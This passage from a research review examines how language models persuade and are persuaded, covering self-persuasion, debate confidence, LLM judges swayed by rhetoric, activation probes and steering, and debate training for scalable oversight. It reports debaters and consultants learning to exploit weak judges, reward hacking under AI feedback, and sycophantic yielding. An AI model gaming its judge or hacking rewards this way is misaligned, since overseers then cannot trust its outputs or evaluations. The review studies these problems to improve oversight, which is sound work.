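A person who writes an essay remembers the effort, the arguments they left out, and the decision to take part. A language model has only the text in its *context window*, the material it can read when it produces the next word. If researchers paste an essay into a new conversation as the model's own earlier turn, the model performs the same calculation as if it had just written the essay, provided the rest of the context is the same. Within one conversation, writing an essay can therefore affect the model only through the essay's text and the label showing who wrote it.

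As a control, researchers can have a model write an essay, then give the same essay to another copy of the model and attribute it to someone else. The essay has to be the same because a model might find its own essays unusually convincing, just as people may choose the arguments that convince them. The table shows what each comparison would measure.

| What the model sees before the question | Purpose |
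|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Gives the starting answer |
| An essay it has just written | Gives the total shift |
| The same essay, attributed to someone else | Gives the shift from reading the arguments |
| Only a note that it previously chose this answer | Gives the shift from wanting to match an earlier answer |

If a model's rating moves 20 points after it writes an essay and 16 points after it reads the same essay as someone else's, authorship accounts for only 4 points. Even those 4 points might not be self-persuasion in the human sense, because the model could be keeping its rating consistent with a position that appears to be its own, without the arguments having any more effect. The note in the last row helps to check this because it gives the model a position but no arguments.

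Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, ran a test similar to the one in that last row on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max. They gave the models moral dilemmas with answers from 1 to 7 and recorded which answer each model preferred. They then added a line presenting a different answer as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. An answer generally influenced the models more when they were told it was their own, even though they had never given it. A model that follows its own essay may therefore partly be keeping to what looks like its earlier position.

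Labels can also affect how models judge quality. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. But models don't always stick to their earlier answers. When Islam and colleagues let models answer before a user disagreed with them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its correct answers more often.

Views on moral dilemmas and politicians may also be easier to shift than knowledge of facts. In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at varying distances from the models' own. The models often moved towards nearby positions on moral questions, but on a small set of factual questions, Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the recommended answers. An essay for a false factual claim might therefore have much less effect on a model than an essay about Putin.

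In some simulations, the simulated participants don't change their attitudes where people do. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in three classic experiments, including the one with the boring task. The simplest simulated participants did not change their attitudes in any condition. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers built a psychological theory, such as cognitive dissonance, into how the participants made decisions. These participants were playing characters and did not write essays, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on GPT-4o. But it suggests that models don't automatically reproduce human self-persuasion.

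### Models that debate each other

A debate gives a model both its own case and its opponent's. A neutral judge who hears a strong rebuttal should become less sure of the side it rebuts. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates on policy motions. Each side gave three speeches and, after each one, privately estimated its chance of winning.

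The two sides' chances of winning have to add up to 100%, so their estimates of their own chances should average 50%. After the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing each other's, the average was 72.9%. After the final speeches, it was 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%, so differences in ability don't explain the increase. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the models' estimates rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

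The rise in confidence may be partly due to models neglecting the case against them. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. Telling models that their opponent was highly skilled also reduced the rise, to 6.7 points.

But a model can expect to win a debate by speaking well, even if it doesn't believe its side is true. Schwardmann and colleagues asked people about debates in other rooms for this reason. Also, Prasad and Nguyen only measured confidence after the models had written a speech, so they could not see how confident the models were before arguing. The attributed-essay control would help here too. Another copy of the model could read the debate so far without taking part and estimate each side's chances. If it was just as confident as the debaters in whichever side it was asked about, arguing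 would have little to do with the rise in confidence.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured something closer to belief and found the opposite shift, with models moving away from the views they had defended. They picked moral dilemmas and requests for potentially harmful help on which two models disagreed. The models debated for ten rounds, each defending its initial view, then answered the original question again. GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B about a quarter of the time.

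Many models gave up the view they were defending after arguing for it at length. If self-persuasion had been the main influence, each model should have become more attached to its view. Some of the changes may be noise, since models don't always answer a dilemma the same way twice. The debaters at human competitions did not move towards their opponents' views.

Geng and colleagues also ran conversations in which only one model tried to persuade the other. Comparing these with the debates gives a rough idea of whether arguing for a view makes a model less likely to abandon it. Under one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 changed its answer 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the technique. This was more often than in the debates, so arguing back may have helped it somewhat. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its answer slightly more often in debates, and the other two models showed no clear difference. The evidence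 is weak because the persuaders had different instructions in the two settings, but it doesn't suggest that defending a view reliably makes a model more likely to keep it.

Models also changed their answers after reading. When Geng and colleagues gave models long political texts to read and summarise, Grok 4 then changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of a long text may influence a model more than any particular reason in it. If so, a model's own essay could shift its answers through its tone, without bringing useful reasons to mind as it might for a person.

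### How long the change lasts

In people, self-persuasion can outlast the argument. At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues repeated their factual questions on the second day. The gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debate, even though the debaters had since argued about at least one unrelated motion.

Writing an essay during a conversation does not change a model's *weights*, the internal numbers set by training. Any resulting shift in the model's views therefore disappears when a new conversation starts without the essay. The shift can return if a memory feature adds the essay, or notes based on it, to later conversations. Training a model on persuasive arguments does change the weights, so any effect on the model's own views could appear in every later conversation.

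It is unclear how long a shift lasts, even within a single conversation. Geng and colleagues asked their final questions right after each task, and Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its view of Putin right after the essay. A few thousand words on another subject might weaken the effect, or the essay might keep influencing answers as long as it stays in the context window.

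## Whether producing and judging arguments use the same internal machinery

Self-persuasion mostly changes a model's answer to the question it has just argued about. A model would have a broader weakness if it judged other people's arguments by the same features it uses to make its own convincing. Suppose training has taught a model that precise percentages make an argument more persuasive, so it adds them to its own arguments and rates other people's arguments higher for including them. A message full of invented percentages could then mislead it on any subject. Further training in persuasion might make it better at arguing with percentages without teaching it to check them.

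Producing and judging arguments could also use separate machinery. An advertiser who knows that a countdown timer sells holidays can still ignore the timer when booking their own. Similarly, a model might use percentages in its arguments because they convince readers, but give percentages no weight when choosing its own answers.

### People who bullshit to persuade

In 2021, Shane Littrell, Evan Risko and Jonathan Fugelsang published evidence of a weakness like this in people. They studied *bullshitting*, which falls just short of outright lying, and distinguished two kinds. Persuasive bullshitters exaggerate to impress or convince others, while evasive bullshitters dodge questions when an honest answer would hurt someone or embarrass them. Their three studies included 826 people from Canada and the United States (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *New study suggests you can bullshit some bullshitters*).

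In the first study in *It turns out you can bullshit a bullshitter after all* (Young, 2021), 219 people reported how often they bullshitted persuasively and evasively. They then rated the profundity of ten meaningless sentences built from buzzwords, including one about access to "the quantum soup itself". They also judged strings of scientific terms and a mix of five real and five fake headlines. People who reported more persuasive bullshitting were more receptive to all three kinds of nonsense. Evasive bullshitting was not linked to receptivity to the first two kinds, but people who reported more of it believed fewer fake headlines.

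Persuasive bullshitters also scored lower on simple tests of numeracy and vocabulary, but the link between persuasive bullshitting and receptivity remained when the researchers controlled for intelligence and analytic thinking.

The third study, with 400 people, comes closest to testing whether people judge by the features they use to persuade. Some participants rated how profound a set of sentences sounded, and others rated how profound the sentences really were. Frequent persuasive bullshitters were bad at separating profound sentences from imitations. Littrell and colleagues concluded that these people treat sounding profound as a sign of being profound.

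However, the studies relied on people's own reports of how often they bullshit, and someone who does it often may be bad at it. Self-reports also depend on self-knowledge, and persuasive bullshitters reported less insight into their own thoughts and behaviour. *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes related research in which the people who were worst at spotting nonsense often thought they were better at it than others. Some of the correlation might also come from people who give high ratings on any questionnaire. The studies therefore show that people who say they bullshit to persuade are easier to fool, but not that skill at persuading makes anyone easier to fool.

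Another 2021 study, by Martin Turpin and colleagues, measured skill at bullshitting separately from willingness to do it. The two experiments had 1,017 participants, according to Dolan (2021) in *New psychology research indicates that bullshitting is sign of intelligence*. Some participants wrote explanations of ten concepts, including invented ones such as "subjunctive scaling", and other people rated how convincing the explanations were. Participants who claimed to know the invented concepts counted as more willing to bullshit. Willingness and skill were unrelated. The more willing participants were more receptive to profound-sounding nonsense, while the more skilled ones did better on vocabulary and reasoning tests.

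Littrell told Kara-Yakoubian that expert bullshitters might be better than other people at detecting bullshit. That would fit the modest link Wright and colleagues found between skill at lying and skill at detecting lies.

It is also unclear whether receptive people are worse at judging claims or just accept more of them. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* cites signal detection research in which people more receptive to nonsense had a lower threshold for accepting claims as true (c, in the terms used for language models) but were no worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′). The third study by Littrell and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, perhaps because judging whether a sentence is profound is a different task from judging whether a claim is true.

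### Models that write better than they judge

In people, understanding usually comes before expert writing. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models differ because developers train them directly to reproduce expert-like text. A model might therefore learn to write a good summary without learning what makes it good.

Their hypothesis compares a model with a person who performs equally well at producing answers for some task t:

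g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should understand such answers better by a reasonably large margin.

West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. The models wrote their own answers to some prompts and had to choose the correct answer from several options for others. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven.

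GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article every time when the other summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. People's accuracy stayed high in both conditions. This matters for resistance because a good misleading argument also contains subtle errors.

The models also made mistakes about text they had written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends building a house spent years "sketching designs", and then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

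In the most relevant comparison, people who produced better answers on a task also tended to be better at choosing answers on it, and this relationship was weaker for GPT-4. This suggests that writing and judging depend on each other less in GPT-4 than in people. But the GPT-4 result compares tasks within one model, so it does not show whether models that write better also judge better. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

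Later research often assumes that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference a *generation-verification gap*, and many self-improvement methods rely on it by having a model write several answers, pick the best and train on it. This assumption is compatible with the work of West and colleagues, because a model could check answers better than it writes them and still check them worse than a person who writes equally good answers.

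*The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews this work and finds that the gap between checking and writing varies. An earlier study had found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions. In controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* did find one, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. The paper therefore attributes the earlier result to Qwen-2 having seen the tested facts very often. So the same model can be much better at checking than at writing on one topic and equally good at both on another.

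The review also describes a theory in which self-improvement gradually brings the two abilities together, which could give the model shared standards it did not start with. If a model trains on whichever of its own arguments it judges best, its writing will come to suit its judgement, including any mistakes in that judgement. A model that overrates invented percentages would learn to invent more of them. Its arguments would then work especially well on copies of itself, but the training would not have made those copies harder to fool.

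Training can also improve both abilities together. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency*, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues (2023) asked models questions and then asked them whether their answers were correct. GPT-4's two responses agreed only 76% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on the cases where its two responses agreed, it got better at both writing answers and checking them.

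### What sways a model acting as a judge

If models write and judge by the same standards, they should prefer their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, even when human raters thought the summaries were equally good. Fine-tuning that made a model better at recognising its own summaries also made it favour them more.

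However, recognising an author is different from finding the text convincing. *Self-Attribution Bias* showed that an authorship label alone can raise a model's rating of identical text.

Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri (2024) offer an explanation of self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that doesn't require a model to recognise its own text. Models gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, whether or not the models had written it. A model writes by choosing words it rates as likely, so its own text usually has low perplexity. The probabilities that guide its writing therefore also seem to influence its judgement. This is probably the clearest behavioural evidence that producing and judging text overlap, although text can be predictable without being persuasive.

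Other studies changed the rhetoric and kept the substance the same. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Yerin Hwang and colleagues added persuasive phrases, such as a claim that most people agree, to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The phrases had no bearing on correctness, but model judges scored the solutions up to 8% higher on average when they were included. Larger models were not much better at ignoring them. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, meaningless padding also made arguments more persuasive. In West and colleagues' study, human raters who preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones often mentioned their length and elegant style.

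But the same rhetoric does not work on every model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword its misleading messages to be more polite or to include statistics. The table shows how well three models resisted each version on medical questions.

| Receiver | Original messages | Polite version | Version with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 32.4% | 28.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 23.6% | 21.5% |
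| Qwen 2.5-72B | 17.2% | 21.5% | 15.9% |

Statistics made GPT-4o-mini easier to mislead and Mistral 7B harder to mislead. Some of the statistics were inconsistent with each other, which may have weakened them, but that wouldn't explain why the models reacted in opposite ways.

This makes it less likely that models have one general "persuasiveness" feature that controls both writing and judging. *Persuasion Index* (2026) comes to a similar view about the text itself. It scores language on 15 rhetorical dimensions and uses the scores to predict persuasion in four datasets. The language that predicted success varied with the dataset, the topic and the side the writer took, so the paper recommends treating persuasion as a context-dependent combination of features. If models do use the same features for writing and judging, there may be many of them, each mattering only for some arguments.

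A model can also write persuasively without being able to recognise what persuades people, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Bozdag and colleagues.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Behaviour alone can't settle whether two abilities share machinery, because two separate mechanisms could have the same bias. Researchers can also look inside the network. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from these numbers, such as whether a person in a conversation has been persuaded. For a yes-or-no property, it calculates:

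p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and b were −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe would estimate a probability of about 82% that the person is persuaded.

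A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests whether changing the activations changes what the model does. Researchers might average a model's activations when it gives in to an argument, average them again when it doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, v, is a *steering direction*. They then replace the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where α sets the strength of the change. If a negative α makes the model give in less often, the direction affects its behaviour.

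In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it read conversations between a persuader and a receiver. One probe estimated whether the receiver had been persuaded, another estimated whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and others estimated the receiver's personality. Each probe needed only about 100 training examples per category, written by GPT-4o.

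The researchers then applied the probes to two other sets of conversations. In one, language models played both roles, and the persuasion probe separated successful from unsuccessful attempts perfectly at the second-to-last turn. In the other, people tried to persuade each other to donate to charity. The probe did best about halfway through these conversations, when receivers usually said whether they would donate.

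The probe seems to have responded mainly to signs of agreement in the conversation. Its estimate fell sharply when one receiver said "I just can't see doing that". It then rose when the two people wished each other a nice day, though the receiver still hadn't agreed to donate. Asking Llama directly worked best at nearly the same points in the conversations as probing did, so the probes may not have found much that couldn't be learned by asking the model.

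These probes provide little evidence about shared machinery, because Llama processed conversations that other models or people had produced and took no part in them as persuader or receiver. To learn how a model persuades, researchers would need to record and change its activations while it wrote an argument. Jaipersaud and colleagues only read Llama's activations and did not change them.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies *attention heads* in the model being persuaded. These are the parts of a network that move information from one place in the text to another. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a few heads largely determine which option it selects. The paper finds that a persuasive message changes a feature that guides this selection, so the heads select the persuader's option. But probes could still distinguish the correct option from the persuader's in the information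 that reached the heads.

If this is how models usually give in, a misled model may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. That would be consistent with some receivers citing the relevant evidence but still following another model's wrong answer. It might also mean that giving in depends on a late step in choosing an answer, which a model may not use the same way when it writes an essay. The paper then looks for a small correction to these heads. Any such correction would also need testing with sound arguments.

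Some evidence suggests that models handle justified and unjustified agreement separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found different directions in models' activations for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without much effect on the others. In principle, steering could therefore make a model less willing to accept false claims without making it reject true ones. But Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test whether the same directions affect how well a model argues.

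### Disabling one ability to test the other

The best test would use a method from the study of brain damage. Some patients speak haltingly but understand most of what they hear, while others speak fluently but understand little. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation* and take it as evidence that speaking and understanding depend on at least partly different parts of the brain.

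With a language model, researchers can create the damage themselves. They would first find the components, such as attention heads, that matter most when the model writes persuasive arguments, and then disable them, for example by replacing each component's output with its average output on ordinary text. After checking that the model had become less persuasive, they would measure how often it accepted misleading arguments and how often it accepted sound ones. They would then do the reverse, disabling the components that matter most for judging arguments and measuring how well the model persuades.

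The table gives invented results for a model that normally persuades 40% of receivers. d′ again measures how well the model tells sound arguments from misleading ones.

| Possible finding | Components disabled | Persuades | Yields to misleading | Yields to sound | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | None | 40% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Shared skill | For persuading | 15% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
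| Shared skill | For judging | 18% | 42% | 58% | 0.40 |
| Shared weakness | For persuading | 15% | 10% | 75% | 1.96 |
| Shared weakness | For judging | 18% | 9% | 74% | 1.98 |
| Double dissociation | For persuading | 15% | 21% | 79% | 1.61 |
| Double dissociation | For judging | 39% | 42% | 58% | 0.40 |

Shared machinery could help or harm resistance. If a model uses the same components to choose strong reasons and to notice weak ones, disabling them would make it worse at both persuading and judging. But if the components respond to confident wording or impressive detail, disabling them would make the model less persuasive and harder to mislead. In a double dissociation, disabling one set of components would mainly affect persuading, and disabling another would mainly affect judging.

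A model could have both a shared skill and a shared weakness. Disabling all the relevant components at once might then leave its resistance unchanged, because the two effects would cancel out. Researchers would have to disable smaller groups of components separately to detect the two effects.

Testing in both directions matters because one ability may be easier to damage than the other. Writing a persuasive essay takes hundreds of words, while accepting or rejecting an argument can take one. Almost any damage might ruin the essay but leave the one-word answer intact, which would look like evidence of separate machinery even if both abilities used the same machinery. Researchers could also mistake general language machinery for machinery specific to arguments. Components that help a model understand English would affect both abilities, but they would also affect summarising and translation.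 Researchers would need to show that disabling the components harmed persuasion and judgement more than it harmed unrelated tasks, and more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers in a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated. A component might therefore matter for judging arguments even if disabling it seems to change nothing.

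No well-known study has run this test in both directions. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* comes closest to covering one of them, by identifying heads that help determine whether a model gives in. A next step would be to disable those heads while the same model writes arguments and see whether the arguments become less persuasive.

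## Training models to debate and persuade

Researchers can also train one ability, rather than disable it, and measure the effect on the other. Several teams have trained models to argue since 2024, but they have mostly measured the effect on the audience rather than on the trained model.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. In *consultancy*, one model argues alone for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped debaters would point out flaws the judge would otherwise miss, making lies harder to defend than the truth.

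One debate in Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. The first debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's plan to have many children. The second says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he has made. The first replies that the grandfather was only airing a personal grievance. The judge can't read the story, so it must decide from the quotations and the debaters' interpretations of them.

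When researchers train models to debate or persuade, the reward usually depends on the judge. If the judge is 80% confident in the first debater's answer at the end, that debater gets a reward of 0.8 and its opponent gets 0.2. A consultant, which argues without an opponent, also gets 0.8 if it leaves the judge 80% confident in its answer. Neither reward depends directly on which answer is correct.

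### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. Each question had two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A tool marked whether each quotation came from the story. Debate and consultancy had the same total word limit, so that better results from debate would not be due just to the judge having more to read.

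| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mostly by having one model write up to 16 versions of each and another pick the version most likely to convince a judge. In debate, this helped debaters arguing for the correct answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, where the consultant has no opponent, it helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more, and judges became less accurate.

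Debate does not always help this much. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models no stronger than it acted as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, where everyone had the same information, debate had at best a small advantage over the judge alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work.

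In another version, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was equally likely to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong, which would give a d′ of about 0. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

### Training debaters to win

Khan and colleagues had mainly selected better arguments, whereas Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to produce them. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in the speaker's answer at the end of the debates that followed from it.

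The researchers used a form of DPO that takes account of how much better one speech did than the other. If the speeches earned rewards r₀ and r₁, the training target for how strongly the model should prefer the first was:

target = 1 / (1 + e^−7(r₀ − r₁))

With rewards of 0.70 and 0.50, the target is about 80%. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, it is about 52%, so the model learns little from such a small difference. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs the same, because it uses only which speech was better.

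After training, the debater beat its earlier version 82.5% of the time, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when reading its debates. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts but not on the new debates. When they trained a consultant with the same method, it became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues tried to work out which part of a debate had helped the judge. They had the consultant argue for each answer separately and showed the two cases to the judge in different ways.

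| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| Cases for both answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Cases for both answers, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

The judge got most of the benefit of a debate from seeing both cases side by side, even though the consultants never responded to each other. Debates with one speech per side, and so no rebuttals, produced judgments as accurate as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that rebuttals had little effect on the judge's decisions. Either these small models did not rebut each other well or the judge did not make use of their rebuttals.

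The opponent may have mattered more during training. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. When GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters that had done best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultant may have learned tricks specific to the judge it trained with.

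The published figures also give a rough idea of how consultancy training affected the judge's d′ and criterion. Suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of correct cases and a share *m* of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each:

accuracy = (a + 1 − m) / 2

agreement with the consultant = (a + m) / 2

The judge agreed with the consultant 36% of the time before this training and about 50% of the time afterwards. If its accuracy was 68% at both points, the rates would be:

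| Consultant | Judge yields to misleading | Judge yields to sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 54% | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| After training | 32% | 68% | 0.94 | 0 |

Consultancy training therefore seems to have made the judge more likely to agree with the consultant, whether or not the consultant was right, and left it about as good as before at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

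### Newer debate training

Later studies trained models to answer questions as well as argue about them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model supplies the rewards. A model trained with RLAIF may learn to fool the judge with wrong answers. This is an example of *reward hacking*, or earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend.

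The study compared three formats. The judge read one speaker (A), a speaker and an opponent (AB), or a speaker, an opponent and the first speaker's reply (ABA). To track whether the judge was still reliable, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If a judge accepts 80 of 100 correct answers and 40 of 100 wrong ones, its MCC is about 0.41.

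When the researchers weakened the judge, its verdicts stayed most reliable over training with ABA, less so with AB, and least with A. Accuracy on held-out problems followed the same order. ABA, which adds a reply to AB, reached nearly the same accuracy with the weakened judge as AB did with the normal judge.

Judges can still be a weak point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes work by Wells and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to train debaters, with a weaker model as judge. This improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper also cites work suggesting that a panel of different judges could help, since a dishonest debater can win by relying on an error that one judge makes consistently.

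In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it, without any training. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, compared with consultancy, which has no critic. For debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the other two pairings, adding a critic made the judge check much less. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

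This is some evidence that a model's judgement affects how useful its arguments are. But a critic can help a judge without being especially persuasive, and the study did not try to improve one skill and then measure the other.

### Whether the debater becomes harder to mislead

Debate can make a judge more accurate without making either debater better at resisting arguments. If one debater makes a false claim and the other exposes it, the judge benefits from hearing both. The first debater might still believe the same claim if someone else made it.

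Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters, so there was no change in resistance to measure. Khan and colleagues' main method did not change the model either, because it only selected the best of 16 arguments the model had written. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debater and measured how often it won and how accurate its judges were. They report no test, before or after training, of how well it resisted misleading arguments, accepted sound ones or judged other debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more accurate answers, but a model can improve at solving problems without becoming better at keeping its answer when someone argues against it.

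Khan and colleagues used some of the same models as debaters and judges, and GPT-4-Turbo was the best in both roles. General capability could easily explain this, as it could explain o4-mini's results in the tests by Bozdag and colleagues.

Debate training might even make models worse at accepting sound arguments. A debater reads its opponent's speech to answer it, and gets no reward for accepting a good point unless doing so impresses the judge. In the debate about the travelling family, each debater called the other's quotation a misinterpretation, though only one answer was correct. A model that practises this thousands of times could learn to find real flaws, to object to everything, or both. Self-persuasion probably would not push the model towards one answer, because Arnesen and colleagues had it argue both sides of each question equally often.

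Researchers could test this by giving a model the same misleading and sound arguments before and after debate training, on questions where it has no assigned side. If the training improves discernment, d′ should rise. If it only makes the model argumentative, the criterion should rise instead.

### Judges that follow the abler advocate

Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so it matters how much a judge's decision depends on the arguer's skill. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Oisin Suttle and David Lillis tested this with 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed about every case, so none had an uncontroversial right answer. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judges.

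The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the advocate's identity made no difference, each one should win about half the time. They measured how far a judge departed from this:

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for the two advocates, and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 50 / 200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the more successful advocate's win rate.

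Every judge favoured some advocates over others. On average, the more successful advocate in each pair won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time.

The stronger advocates may have won by raising points that the judge should have considered. To check this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. This slightly reduced the influence of the advocate's identity for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from how the advocates presented their points.

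A judge that seems hard to persuade may also be unable to tell which argument is better. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two more tests. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, they gave the judge only an argument by GPT-5.1 against the decision the judge had reached on its own. The table shows the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Average win rate of the more successful advocate | Decision changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
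|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano was about as hard to sway as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it heard both sides. But it was usually persuaded when it heard only one, and it changed more than half of its decisions when the two sides spoke in reverse order, so its apparent resistance came largely from inconsistency. A model like this would be a poor judge for debate training, because a debater's reward could depend more on speaking order than on its arguments.

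GPT-5.1 wrote all the one-sided arguments, so it was tested on arguments as persuasive as any in the study. It changed its decision only 17% of the time, compared with 76% for DeepSeek-chat. Being able to write these arguments did not make GPT-5.1 especially vulnerable to them. Its general capability may have protected it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, another strong model, changed its decision even less often.

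How often a model gave in also depended on the setting. When the conversation included the judge's own earlier decision, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in 55% of the time instead of 11%, while GPT-5.1 gave in slightly less often. Islam and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tests of a debater before and after training would therefore need to use the same setting.

### Training models only to persuade

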